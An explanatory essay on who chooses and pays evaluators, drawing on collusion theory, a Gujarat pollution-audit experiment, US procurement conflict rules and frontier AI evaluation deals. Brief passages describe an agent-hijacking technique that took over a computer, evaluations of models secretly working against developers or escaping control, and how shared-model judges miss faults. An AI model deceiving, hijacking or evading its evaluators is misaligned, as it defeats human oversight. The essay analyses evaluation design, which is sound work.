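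A warranty also changes the hospital's incentives. If the hospital gets money back when the system does badly, it has less reason to train its nurses to respond and more reason to count doubtful cases against the contractor. It now stands to gain from its own measurements. The contractor could ask to see the records, but it would find the hospital's judgements as hard to check as the hospital had found the contractor's.

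The parties can most easily agree on a warranty for failures with an obvious cause, such as a system that stops sounding alarms, but the contractor already has good reason to look for those failures.

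## Separate evaluators and who chooses and pays them

A hospital that can't test an AI system itself could require the contractor to hire an outside firm to test the finished system, and pay the contractor only if the system passes. This moves the conflict of interest from the contractor to the evaluator. The evaluator gets no share of the contractor's fee, but the contractor chooses and pays it, and will choose an evaluator again when it sells a system to its next client. An evaluator that fails the system can expect to lose that future work.

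### How a supervisor comes to side with the agent

Economists use "collusion" for any agreement, open or tacit, in which an evaluator favours a builder in return for a benefit. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the working paper behind his 1986 article, adds a supervisor to the usual principal and agent. The supervisor produces nothing; its job is to learn and report something about the agent's work that the principal can't see. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, and the principal sees only that they have arrived, so an engineer examines a sample and reports how many are faulty.

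If the principal can see every payment among himself, the engineer and the worker, he can solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed salary. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the principal learns as much as if he had examined the sample himself. The principal can then cut the worker's pay when there are many faults.

The solution fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A favorable report saves the worker money, which the two can share. Tying the engineer's pay to the report doesn't help, because the pair will submit whichever report brings them the most money in total and split it. The worker then has no reason to be careful, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer.

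These hidden rewards are seldom cash. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied the French tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and gave their own superiors little reliable information.

The engineer is useless in this example because the principal has nothing to compare the report with. If the principal later observes something related to the true quality of the parts, he can make the engineer's pay depend on that as well. To prevent collusion, he must make the supervisor and the agent together lose at least as much from a false report as they gain from it.

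### The price of a false pass

In an invented example, a false pass is worth 10 to the builder and brings the evaluator repeat business worth 3. The hospital re-checks some of the evaluator's reports, and an evaluator that a re-check exposes pays a penalty of 20. If the probability of a re-check is p, the evaluator has no reason to give a false pass as long as

20p ≥ 3,

so the hospital must re-check at least 15% of passes.

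The builder might offer the evaluator more than repeat business. If it can hand over its whole gain of 10, the hospital must re-check half of all passes. This assumes that the builder keeps its 10 even when a re-check exposes the evaluator. If the hospital can take the money back, the builder and evaluator have only 10(1 − p) to share on average, and re-checking a third of passes is enough.

Favours also tend to be worth less to the evaluator than what the builder gives up to provide them. If the builder gives up 10 to provide a favour worth 5, the required probability falls from 50% to 25%. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) links such losses to the colluding parties' attitudes to risk.

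The hospital could instead reward the evaluator for each fault it finds and proves. In the earlier contract where the builder earned 10 for a system with no reported fault, a reward of 2.5 was enough to make a separate evaluator search. But the builder could offer the evaluator up to 10 to stay silent, so the reward has to rise to 10 to make the evaluator report what it finds. It shouldn't go higher, because the builder and evaluator would then gain by planting a fault and sharing the reward.

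A third option is to reduce what the builder gains from a pass. If a pass were worth 5 to the builder instead of 10, a re-check probability of 25% would deter even an evaluator that could receive the whole gain. Tirole likewise concludes that the possibility of collusion limits how strongly an organisation can reward its members. He also argues that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, which may be one reason organisations use outside consultants and rotate their officials. A hospital could insist on a new evaluator for each contract, but each one would have to learn how the system works.

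An evaluator can also help a builder without reporting anything false. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor that takes a payment to stop monitoring. Similarly, an evaluator of the warning system might agree to leave dialysis patients out of the test. A re-check that only repeated the same test would confirm the evaluator's report.

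### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, those with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. To keep audits accurate, the rules bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify a firm that files inaccurate reports.

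*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found signs that these safeguards weren't working. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

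Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays the auditor | The plant | A central pool of research funds |
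| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in year 1; 35,000 to 52,500 in year 2, depending on accuracy |
| Re-checks | None announced to auditors | 20% of readings, by engineering colleges, without warning |

In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The engineering colleges never audited plants of this class, so they did not compete with the audit firms whose work they re-checked.

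Towards the end of the second year, Duflo and colleagues had the colleges re-check plants in both groups. Under the usual system, auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, but the re-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the re-check readings fell in that range.

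Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system were 29 percentage points more likely than the re-checkers to report a reading as within the limit. The reforms cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but didn't eliminate false reporting. Auditors under the reformed system still put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Better auditors can't explain the difference, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed one.

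About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the usual group. The reduction was clear only for water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few plants in the usual group with very high readings account for part of the result. Capping those readings at the 99th percentile shrinks the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think that the high readings were genuine.

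### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment measured only the combined effect of the four changes, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one separately. They argue that some would do little alone. Without re-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, a firm known to be lenient would get more work even if someone re-checked its readings. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

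Bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some evidence about their separate effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump in the other group. The bonuses are a plausible cause, but they began for every auditor in the reformed group at once, so anything else that changed for that group at the same time could also have caused the jump.

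A hospital that assigned evaluators at random but let contractors pay them therefore couldn't count on an 80% reduction in false reports.

Pollution is also easier to re-check than the performance of an AI system. The auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places by the same standard methods. Two honest evaluators of an AI system can disagree widely, for example because they define sepsis differently. Unless the principal fixes the test in advance, an evaluator contradicted by a re-check can always say that it used a different method. AI is easier to re-check in one respect, because an evaluator can run the same version of a system on the same cases again if the builder has kept that version. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so a re-check ten days later may differ even if both measurements were honest.

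Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it could take. Specialised AI tests may have only a few qualified evaluators, some of whom may already work for the builder.

The plants also had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them at least once in the year before the experiment. If nobody acts on an AI evaluation, making it more accurate gives the builder little reason to improve the system.

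### Evaluators that sell to the companies they rank

Developers may pay evaluators for training data as well as for testing. Some companies sell AI developers the example answers and human ratings used to train their models, and also publish rankings of the finished models. Scale AI, for example, has sold training data to developers and run the SEAL leaderboards. Outsiders can't repeat the SEAL tests because the questions are private. A company with both businesses has a reason to please its largest customers, and readers of its rankings may not know who those customers are.

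Such a company could favour a customer without meaning to. If the people who wrote example answers for one developer later judge competing models, they will probably prefer answers like their own. The developer's model was trained to write like them, so it has an advantage even if nobody leaks the test questions.

Suppose two equally good models are compared 800 times, and each would win 400 if the judges were neutral. If this preference turns one in ten of the customer's losses into wins, the customer's model wins by 440 to 360. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so readers would take it for a real difference in quality, and more comparisons would make them more confident in that mistake.

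The usual reply to such worries is that favouritism puts an evaluator's reputation at risk, and its rankings are worth little once readers stop believing them. If exposure would cost the evaluator 60 in lost business, a 5% chance of exposure cancels a gain of 3 from favouritism. Rankings also have a safeguard that the audit of a single plant lacks. Moving one developer up moves another down, and the developer that loses its place has the expertise to notice and a strong reason to complain.

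This protection is weaker when the questions are private. If secrecy lowers the chance of exposure to 2%, the expected loss is 1.2, and favouring the customer is profitable. Complaints from competitors also protect the evaluator's other customers better than they protect a small developer that buys nothing from the evaluator.

Reputation can even make matters worse when a builder picks its own tester, because the builder may want leniency, whereas a reader choosing a ranking wants accuracy. Duflo and colleagues point out that audit firms in Gujarat had a reason to become known as lenient. They also cite a study by Strobl and Xia comparing a credit-rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Credit-rating agencies depend heavily on their reputation,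 so this is some evidence that reputation alone isn't enough.

### Degrees of independence

Contracts and professional codes usually treat an evaluator as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, instead grades independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. The first is about incentives. The second is about the "substrate", meaning the technical components a system depends on, such as its underlying model, tools and safety filters. The third is about who could alter the evidence without anyone noticing.

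| Grade | Who controls the evaluator | What the evaluator's tools share with the tested system | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The builder or operator, reviewing its own work | The same model, tools, filters and hosting | The tested system itself |
| 1 | The same organisation, through a second team | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the model's provider |
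| 2 | A separate organisation that the builder pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it commits the record to a log that outsiders witness |
| 3 | Someone other than the builder, who appoints and pays it and can enforce access | No component that learned from data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the record |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the reasoning that anyone who wants an undeserved pass will attack the weakest point. An evaluator appointed by a regulator would get a 3 for incentives. But if it uses a system's own model to test that system and relies on the system's account of what it did, it gets a 0 on the other two scales and a 0 overall. When a company won't disclose which components it uses, the protocol allows at most a 1 on the second scale.

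The three separate grades are more informative than the overall grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate what their scheme implies for four kinds of fault, such as a duplicate invoice or an altered log. An in-house team with completely different technology and secure records gets a 1 for incentives and a 3 on the other two scales. For the kind of fault it handles worst, it finds and reports 51.6% of what the tested system missed. The equivalent figure for an outside firm with a 2 on every scale is 45.8%, although its overall grade is higher. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the probabilities behind these figures instead of measuring them, so the figures aren't estimates for any real audit. But they show that a 2 for incentives needn't be worth the same as a 2 for technology.

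High grades also don't guarantee that the test covered what matters. For example, a tamper-proof log may come from a test that included no dialysis patients.

### An outside evaluator with the builder's model

Evaluators increasingly use language models to judge other AI systems because human review is slow and expensive. If the judging model is the builder's own, or closely related to it, a financially independent evaluator can still repeat the builder's mistakes.

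Suppose the hospital's warning system uses a language model to read nurses' notes. Of 100 patients who deteriorate, the system flags 90 and misses ten because the model misreads their notes. The hospital hires an evaluator that has no dealings with the contractor, but the evaluator uses the same language model to decide from the notes which patients deteriorated. The model again misreads the notes of nine of the ten missed patients, so the evaluator counts only 91 patients who deteriorated, 90 of whom the system flagged, and reports a detection rate of 99% instead of 90%.

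If a different model also misread nine patients' notes, but its errors were unrelated to the system's, they would fall mostly on patients the system had flagged, and the reported rate would still be about 90% on average. The inflated score comes from errors that the system and its evaluator share, and no rule about how the evaluator is appointed or paid would remove that overlap.

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an outside firm that uses the tested system's model family on well-protected records has grades of 2, 0 and 2. It finds and reports only 8.9% of the faults the system missed. Altered logs are an exception, because the protected records reveal them automatically. The low figure follows mainly from their assumption that a judge from the same family will miss 90% of what the system misses, for the same reason. Nobody has yet measured that share for real audits.

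Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, even 100 judges would be worth only about 2.3.

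People who check the notes themselves don't share the model's components, though they may find the same notes hard to read. Giving clinicians only the cases where the system and the judge disagree would save time but miss the errors the two share. In the example, the system and the judge agree on nine of the system's ten mistakes, so the clinicians also need to check a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

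## Procurement rules against contractors judging their own work

If the invented hospital belonged to the US Department of Veterans Affairs, it would have to buy the warning system under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most US government purchases. US procurement rules have dealt with contractors' conflicts of interest since the early 1960s. They mainly cover firms whose work on one contract could affect what they earn elsewhere, and contain much less about contracts that pay one firm to both build and test a system.

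### Three kinds of conflict

A firm has an organisational conflict of interest if its other activities or relationships could keep it from giving the government impartial advice, impair its objectivity in the contract work, or give it an unfair competitive advantage. Szeliga (2006), in *Conflict and Intrigue in Government Contracts*, divides these conflicts into three kinds:

- Unequal access to information: a firm has seen a competitor's confidential data, or non-public details of a purchase it is bidding for.
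- Biased ground rules: a firm helps write the requirements for a purchase and then competes for it.
- Impaired objectivity: a firm has to make judgements that affect its own income, for example by reviewing a system that its sister company built.

A contractor would have the second kind of conflict if it chose the definition of deterioration and then bid to build the warning system. It would have the third kind if it tested the finished system for the government while a related firm sold it.

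### What the regulation forbids

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026) bars a firm from evaluating its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards to keep it objective. A firm that directs the engineering of a system, which can include setting test requirements and evaluating test data, may not supply that system or its major components. These rules are only examples of a broader principle against conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgement, and officials must examine each purchase on its facts.

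The ban on supplying the system applies only to engineering firms without overall responsibility for developing or producing it, so a builder with that responsibility can evaluate test data on its own system without breaking this rule. Part 9 of the regulation also allows contractors to test the first articles they make, as an alternative to government testing. A bundled contract for an AI system is therefore not automatically forbidden, and the agency has to decide whether the builder's test is good enough.

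The regulation also lets a firm write the specifications for a product it developed and then supply that product. The regulation treats the firm's advantage over competitors as unavoidable and fair, because the developer can often start production sooner and knows more about the product. But a firm hired only to write specifications for a computer system may not bid for the first hardware purchase based on them.

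In December 2022, Congress told the FAR Council, which writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, to revise the conflict rules. In January 2025, the Council published a proposal in the Federal Register (2025) to move them to a new subpart, 3.12. A rewrite of the whole regulation then began, but it kept the conflict rules in subpart 9.5, according to Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), a comparison of the old and new texts. The Council formally proposed the rewritten Part 9 on 18 September 2026, and that version also leaves the substance of the conflict rules unchanged, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

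Agencies may also use AI to judge bids. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal acquisition rule covers this. If an agency scored bids with a language model whose developer was one of the bidders, the ban on firms evaluating their own offers might apply, but its drafters had human evaluators in mind.

### A protest over a contractor's own products

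A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews whether the agency followed the rules. In 2006, the GAO decided two protests by Alion Science and Technology over a contract to advise the Defense Department on radio spectrum use. The agency had chosen ITT, which also made equipment that used the spectrum. Under the contract, ITT would have had to analyse its own products and those of its competitors.

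ITT proposed that a separate subcontractor do the tasks where ITT had a conflict. The GAO upheld Alion's first protest in January because the agency hadn't properly worked out how much of the contract the conflict affected, and so couldn't judge whether the subcontractor could handle all the affected work. The agency then analyzed the conflict more thoroughly, and the GAO rejected Alion's second protest in September. The decisions allowed the arrangement but required the agency to examine it in detail.

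### From avoidance to waiver

The contracting officer, the official in charge of a purchase, must look for conflicts as early as possible and deal with any significant ones before awarding the contract. The officer writes an analysis of any significant potential conflict and recommends a remedy, which a more senior official approves, changes or rejects. If the remedy limits what the winning firm may do later, bidders must be told in advance.

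The agency can often avoid the conflict by using separate contracts for building and evaluation from the start. It can also exclude a firm from later work. For example, a firm that wrote a test might be barred from competing to build the first system tested with it. The contract must say when the exclusion ends, either on a fixed date or after a particular event. For a firm that directs a system's engineering, the exclusion can last for the life of the system.

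If the agency still wants the firm with the conflict, it can have its own staff or a firewalled subcontractor do the affected tasks. A firewalled subcontractor is a separate company that works without the main contractor directing it or influencing its conclusions. The firewall works best if the subcontractor reports directly to the agency. If the main contractor chooses and pays the subcontractor, the subcontractor has the same reason to be lenient as an evaluator that depends on a builder for repeat business.

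A firewall inside one company is weaker, because it blocks information but doesn't change who gets the money. Suppose a company's testing division earns 200,000 dollars whatever the result, and its building division earns another million if the system passes. Even if the two divisions never speak, the company's managers still prefer a pass, and they control the testers' budgets and promotions.

For similar reasons, the GAO saw no basis in a 1995 decision quoted by Szeliga for distinguishing a firm from its affiliates when the concern is impaired objectivity or biased ground rules. Szeliga discusses firewalls as a remedy for unequal access to information, but recusal and agency oversight for impaired objectivity.

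Agencies can also waive the rules if the agency head or a senior official approves a written request that describes the extent of the conflict. In 2004, a federal court upheld a protest because an agency had neither waived a conflict nor reduced it. Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025) describes a 2011 proposal that would have let agencies accept the risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver. The Council withdrew that proposal in 2021.

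*A Versatile Prism* (Yukins 2010) analyses procurement law with the principal-agent model. The public is the principal, the procurement official is its agent, and the contractor is the official's agent. Monitoring and penalties reduce the harm from conflicting interests but never eliminate it, and beyond some point reducing it further costs more than it saves. A waiver can therefore be sensible, but an official who wants to meet a deadline may approve one that the public would have refused. This is a good reason to require written grounds and a senior signature.

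These rules depend on the agency learning about the conflict. Many agencies require bidders to disclose their conflicts, and a firm that hides one can lose the contract or be barred from future ones. In a 2003 case, an appeals court upheld a false-claims judgment against a contractor that had failed to disclose a proposed subcontractor's conflict.

### Independent testing of weapons

US defence law separates building from testing more firmly. Developmental tests help engineers find and fix faults, while operational tests show whether typical military users can rely on a system in realistic combat conditions. In 1983, Congress created an office for operational testing whose director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense. The director may advise on developmental testing but may not be in charge of it.

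Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code, a major weapons programme must complete an operational test before it can go beyond a small initial production run. The builder's employees may not help conduct that test unless they would also operate, maintain or support the system in combat. The Pentagon's director of operational testing may not hire a firm for advice on testing a system the firm helped to develop, produce or test, unless the director states in writing that enough safeguards exist to keep the advice impartial. A separate provision bars contractors that helped to develop or produce the system from helping to set the criteria for collecting data and judging performance.

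The law doesn't guarantee the office enough staff to do this work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. A smaller office can observe fewer tests and has less time to question the data that programmes send it. The rules on operational testing also focus on major programmes, so they may not cover an AI tool that the military buys as ordinary software.

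### When the tested system keeps changing

In June 2026, the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current methods could support that promise. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions about the system being tested that underlie them, all of which AI agents weaken.

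One assumption is that the system stays the same after the test. An agent that remembers earlier sessions can behave differently a week later, even if nobody has updated it. Agents also choose their own sources and tools, and may delegate work to other agents that weren't part of the test. When a task takes several steps, a small variation in one output changes the input to the next, so repeating the test gives less assurance than it would for a single answer.

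Richard and colleagues conclude that a test can satisfy every formal requirement without justifying confidence in a system's behaviour in the field. They think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent behaves acceptably within a defined mission, if the methods mature. Because some of the evidence can only come from monitoring the system in service, commanders would have to keep reviewing the decision to use it, with conditions for when evidence expires and someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

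Continuous monitoring makes independence harder to maintain. An outside team can run a single test before production with a modest staff, but monitoring requires people and access for as long as the system is in use. If the builder maintains the agent and keeps its logs, the military may come to rely on the builder to report changes in the agent's behaviour.

### Guidance on civilian AI purchases

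In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on civilian agencies' use of AI, replacing guidance from 2024. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which would probably include the hospital's warning system. Agencies must test such a system before using it and assess its likely effects, including through an independent review by someone within the agency. That reviewer works for the organisation that wants to use the system, not for the builder. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, a second team in the operator's own organisation scores only 1 out of 3 for independence of incentives.

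The memorandum also requires agencies that can't see a model's code or data to evaluate it another way, such as by querying the system and observing its answers, or by sending evaluation data to the vendor and getting results back. Sending the data gives the vendor control of the test, so it could return only the best of several runs or keep the test cases. The 2024 guidance had told agencies to make sure that developers weren't training their systems on the test data.

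A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, calls for contract terms that let agencies monitor a system's performance throughout the contract. An agency with these terms can check the vendor's figures later, but it still needs staff who know how.

### A European rule on earlier involvement

The European Union's 2014 directive on public procurement covers firms that help prepare a purchase and then want to bid for it. The buyer must share the relevant information with the other bidders and give them enough time to prepare their offers. It may exclude the firm only if there is no other way to treat bidders equally, and must first let the firm show that its involvement won't distort competition. This is more favorable to a consultant that helped plan an AI system than the US rule, which, with some exceptions, bars firms from supplying goods or services after writing the requirements for them.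 But sharing information wouldn't remove the consultant's conflict of interest if it later had to test its own system.

### What separation costs

Excluding firms from bidding can raise the price. Suppose each bidder's cost of building a system is equally likely to be anything from 400,000 to 600,000 dollars, and the cheapest bidder wins at a price equal to the second-lowest cost. The average price is then 480,000 dollars with four bidders, 500,000 with three, and about 533,000 with two. An agency that excludes one of four equally capable firms pays 20,000 more on average, not counting the cost of hiring a separate evaluator. That may be worth paying to avoid a biased test, but excluding a second firm adds about another 33,000.

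Mergers can make the problem worse by bringing a builder and its evaluator under the same owner. According to Szeliga, the defence contractor Titan stopped work on some programmes that also involved Lockheed Martin, and sold others, while the two companies were in merger talks. Few firms can build or test the most advanced AI systems, so a single merger could leave an agency without a suitable independent evaluator. Excluding a builder from testing can also deprive the agency of some of the builder's knowledge of its system.

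Resolving a conflict takes time too. In February 2001, the GAO upheld a protest by Johnson Controls over the winning firm's conflict of interest. It rejected another protest in the same dispute that August, after the firm had put a plan in place to reduce the conflict. Six months may be long enough for the builder of an AI system to replace the model that the agency planned to test. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, contracting officers should avoid unnecessary delays and paperwork, and they need to document their judgement only when there is a substantive issue.

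## Outside evaluation of frontier AI models

A government agency that buys an AI system can make independent testing a condition of the contract. Few customers can do this with a general-purpose model built for everyone. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models, largely decide who tests their models, what the testers see and what the public learns. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing evaluators into their offices, and some of those terms became public.

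### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the July 2026 version, the company's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to release the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only if the case for release depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

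Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if two conditions hold. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or have plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The second is that the public version of the report leaves out so much that an outside reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board and trust judge whether the conditions hold, though the trust can also ask for a review at any time. Anthropic has gone further than this requires, and METR's list of publications includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

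Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and the trust must approve them. A reviewing organisation "may not have a financial interest in Anthropic", and neither may the people who do the review or their managers. Those people also can't have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. The policy's example of unsuitable reviewers is teams whose success depends "entirely" on work for Anthropic and similar companies. A large consultancy that earned a tenth of its income from AI companies would not fit that description. The rules don't explicitly bar a reviewer from also advising Anthropic or helping to build its systems, although a general ban on conflicts of interest might cover this.

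Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since the executives have already approved the report by then, criticism may come too late to affect a release.

An outside evaluator can still criticize a developer bluntly. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly argued that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months later, so in this case the evaluator did not lose its position by criticizing the developer publicly.

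### Where evaluators get their money

METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free access to the companies' models. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, generally charges its clients a market rate. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo's pay can't depend on what it finds. It also refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. These norms remove any reward for a particular result except the hope of another contract. They don't address whether Apollo may advise a company it also evaluates.

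Evaluators can be biased for reasons other than fees. Leicht's older essay *The AI Eval Political Economy* points out that alarming results about a model's capabilities attract press coverage. They can also suit the developer, because a frightening model sounds powerful. Leicht adds that the same donors often fund both evaluators and groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations. He would prefer that governments and civil society hire commercial evaluators, so that the people who run the tests are not also arguing for more of them.

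Governments also run their own institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Its testers first thought the flaws were harmless, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, they could take over the computer the agent was using in about half of their attempts. Even a government institute depends on the developer's goodwill, because a voluntary agreement does not require a company to provide its next model.

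For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read confidential evidence about the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR is easier to trust than the companies because they sell AI models.

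### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

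Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms seem to be the result of hard bargaining. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

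METR is the only evaluator on these terms, which form the top level of a three-level scheme. Evaluators on the middle level get less access but can also publish without permission. An evaluator on the lowest level does a narrow study and needs Anthropic's approval to publish it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is working at this lowest level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If Anthropic approves a favourable review, readers can't tell whether it would have approved an unfavourable one.

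Anthropic has also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic seems to accept this principle. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions Anthropic sets for evaluators of frontier models: expertise, enough access, freedom to publish, and economic and operational independence from the company. It's hard to see how Accenture meets the independence condition. Accenture could lose sales if it reported a serious fault in Claude, a conflict of interest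 that US procurement rules would class as impaired objectivity.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The table combines the accounts in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data and records; OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can talk to and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
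| METR | Assess alignment (whether models do what their developer intends) and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | "Agreed access", which OpenAI hasn't defined |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", without further detail |

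OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Mother Jones reaches the same conclusion and discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

Goodfire's role also combines evaluation with building. It will use its own software to find unwanted behaviour during training and help OpenAI correct it. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. If Goodfire later reported on how well the finished model behaved, it would partly be evaluating its own corrections.

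METR takes no money from AI companies and Apollo usually charges them, so the four evaluators probably don't all have the same financial relationship with OpenAI. None of the reported terms lets an evaluator stop a release.

### What the developer can keep back

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo will have six people at the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

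Under these terms, OpenAI can't remove an unfavourable finding without leaving a trace, but Apollo has to discover the problem first. Whether it does depends partly on whom it interviews. Suppose ten of a company's 100 researchers know of a serious problem. An evaluator that interviews eight researchers chosen at random has a 58% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company picks the eight and leaves those ten out, the chance is zero. This could happen even if the company doesn't intend to hide anything, because it might pick the people who seem to know most about the subject.

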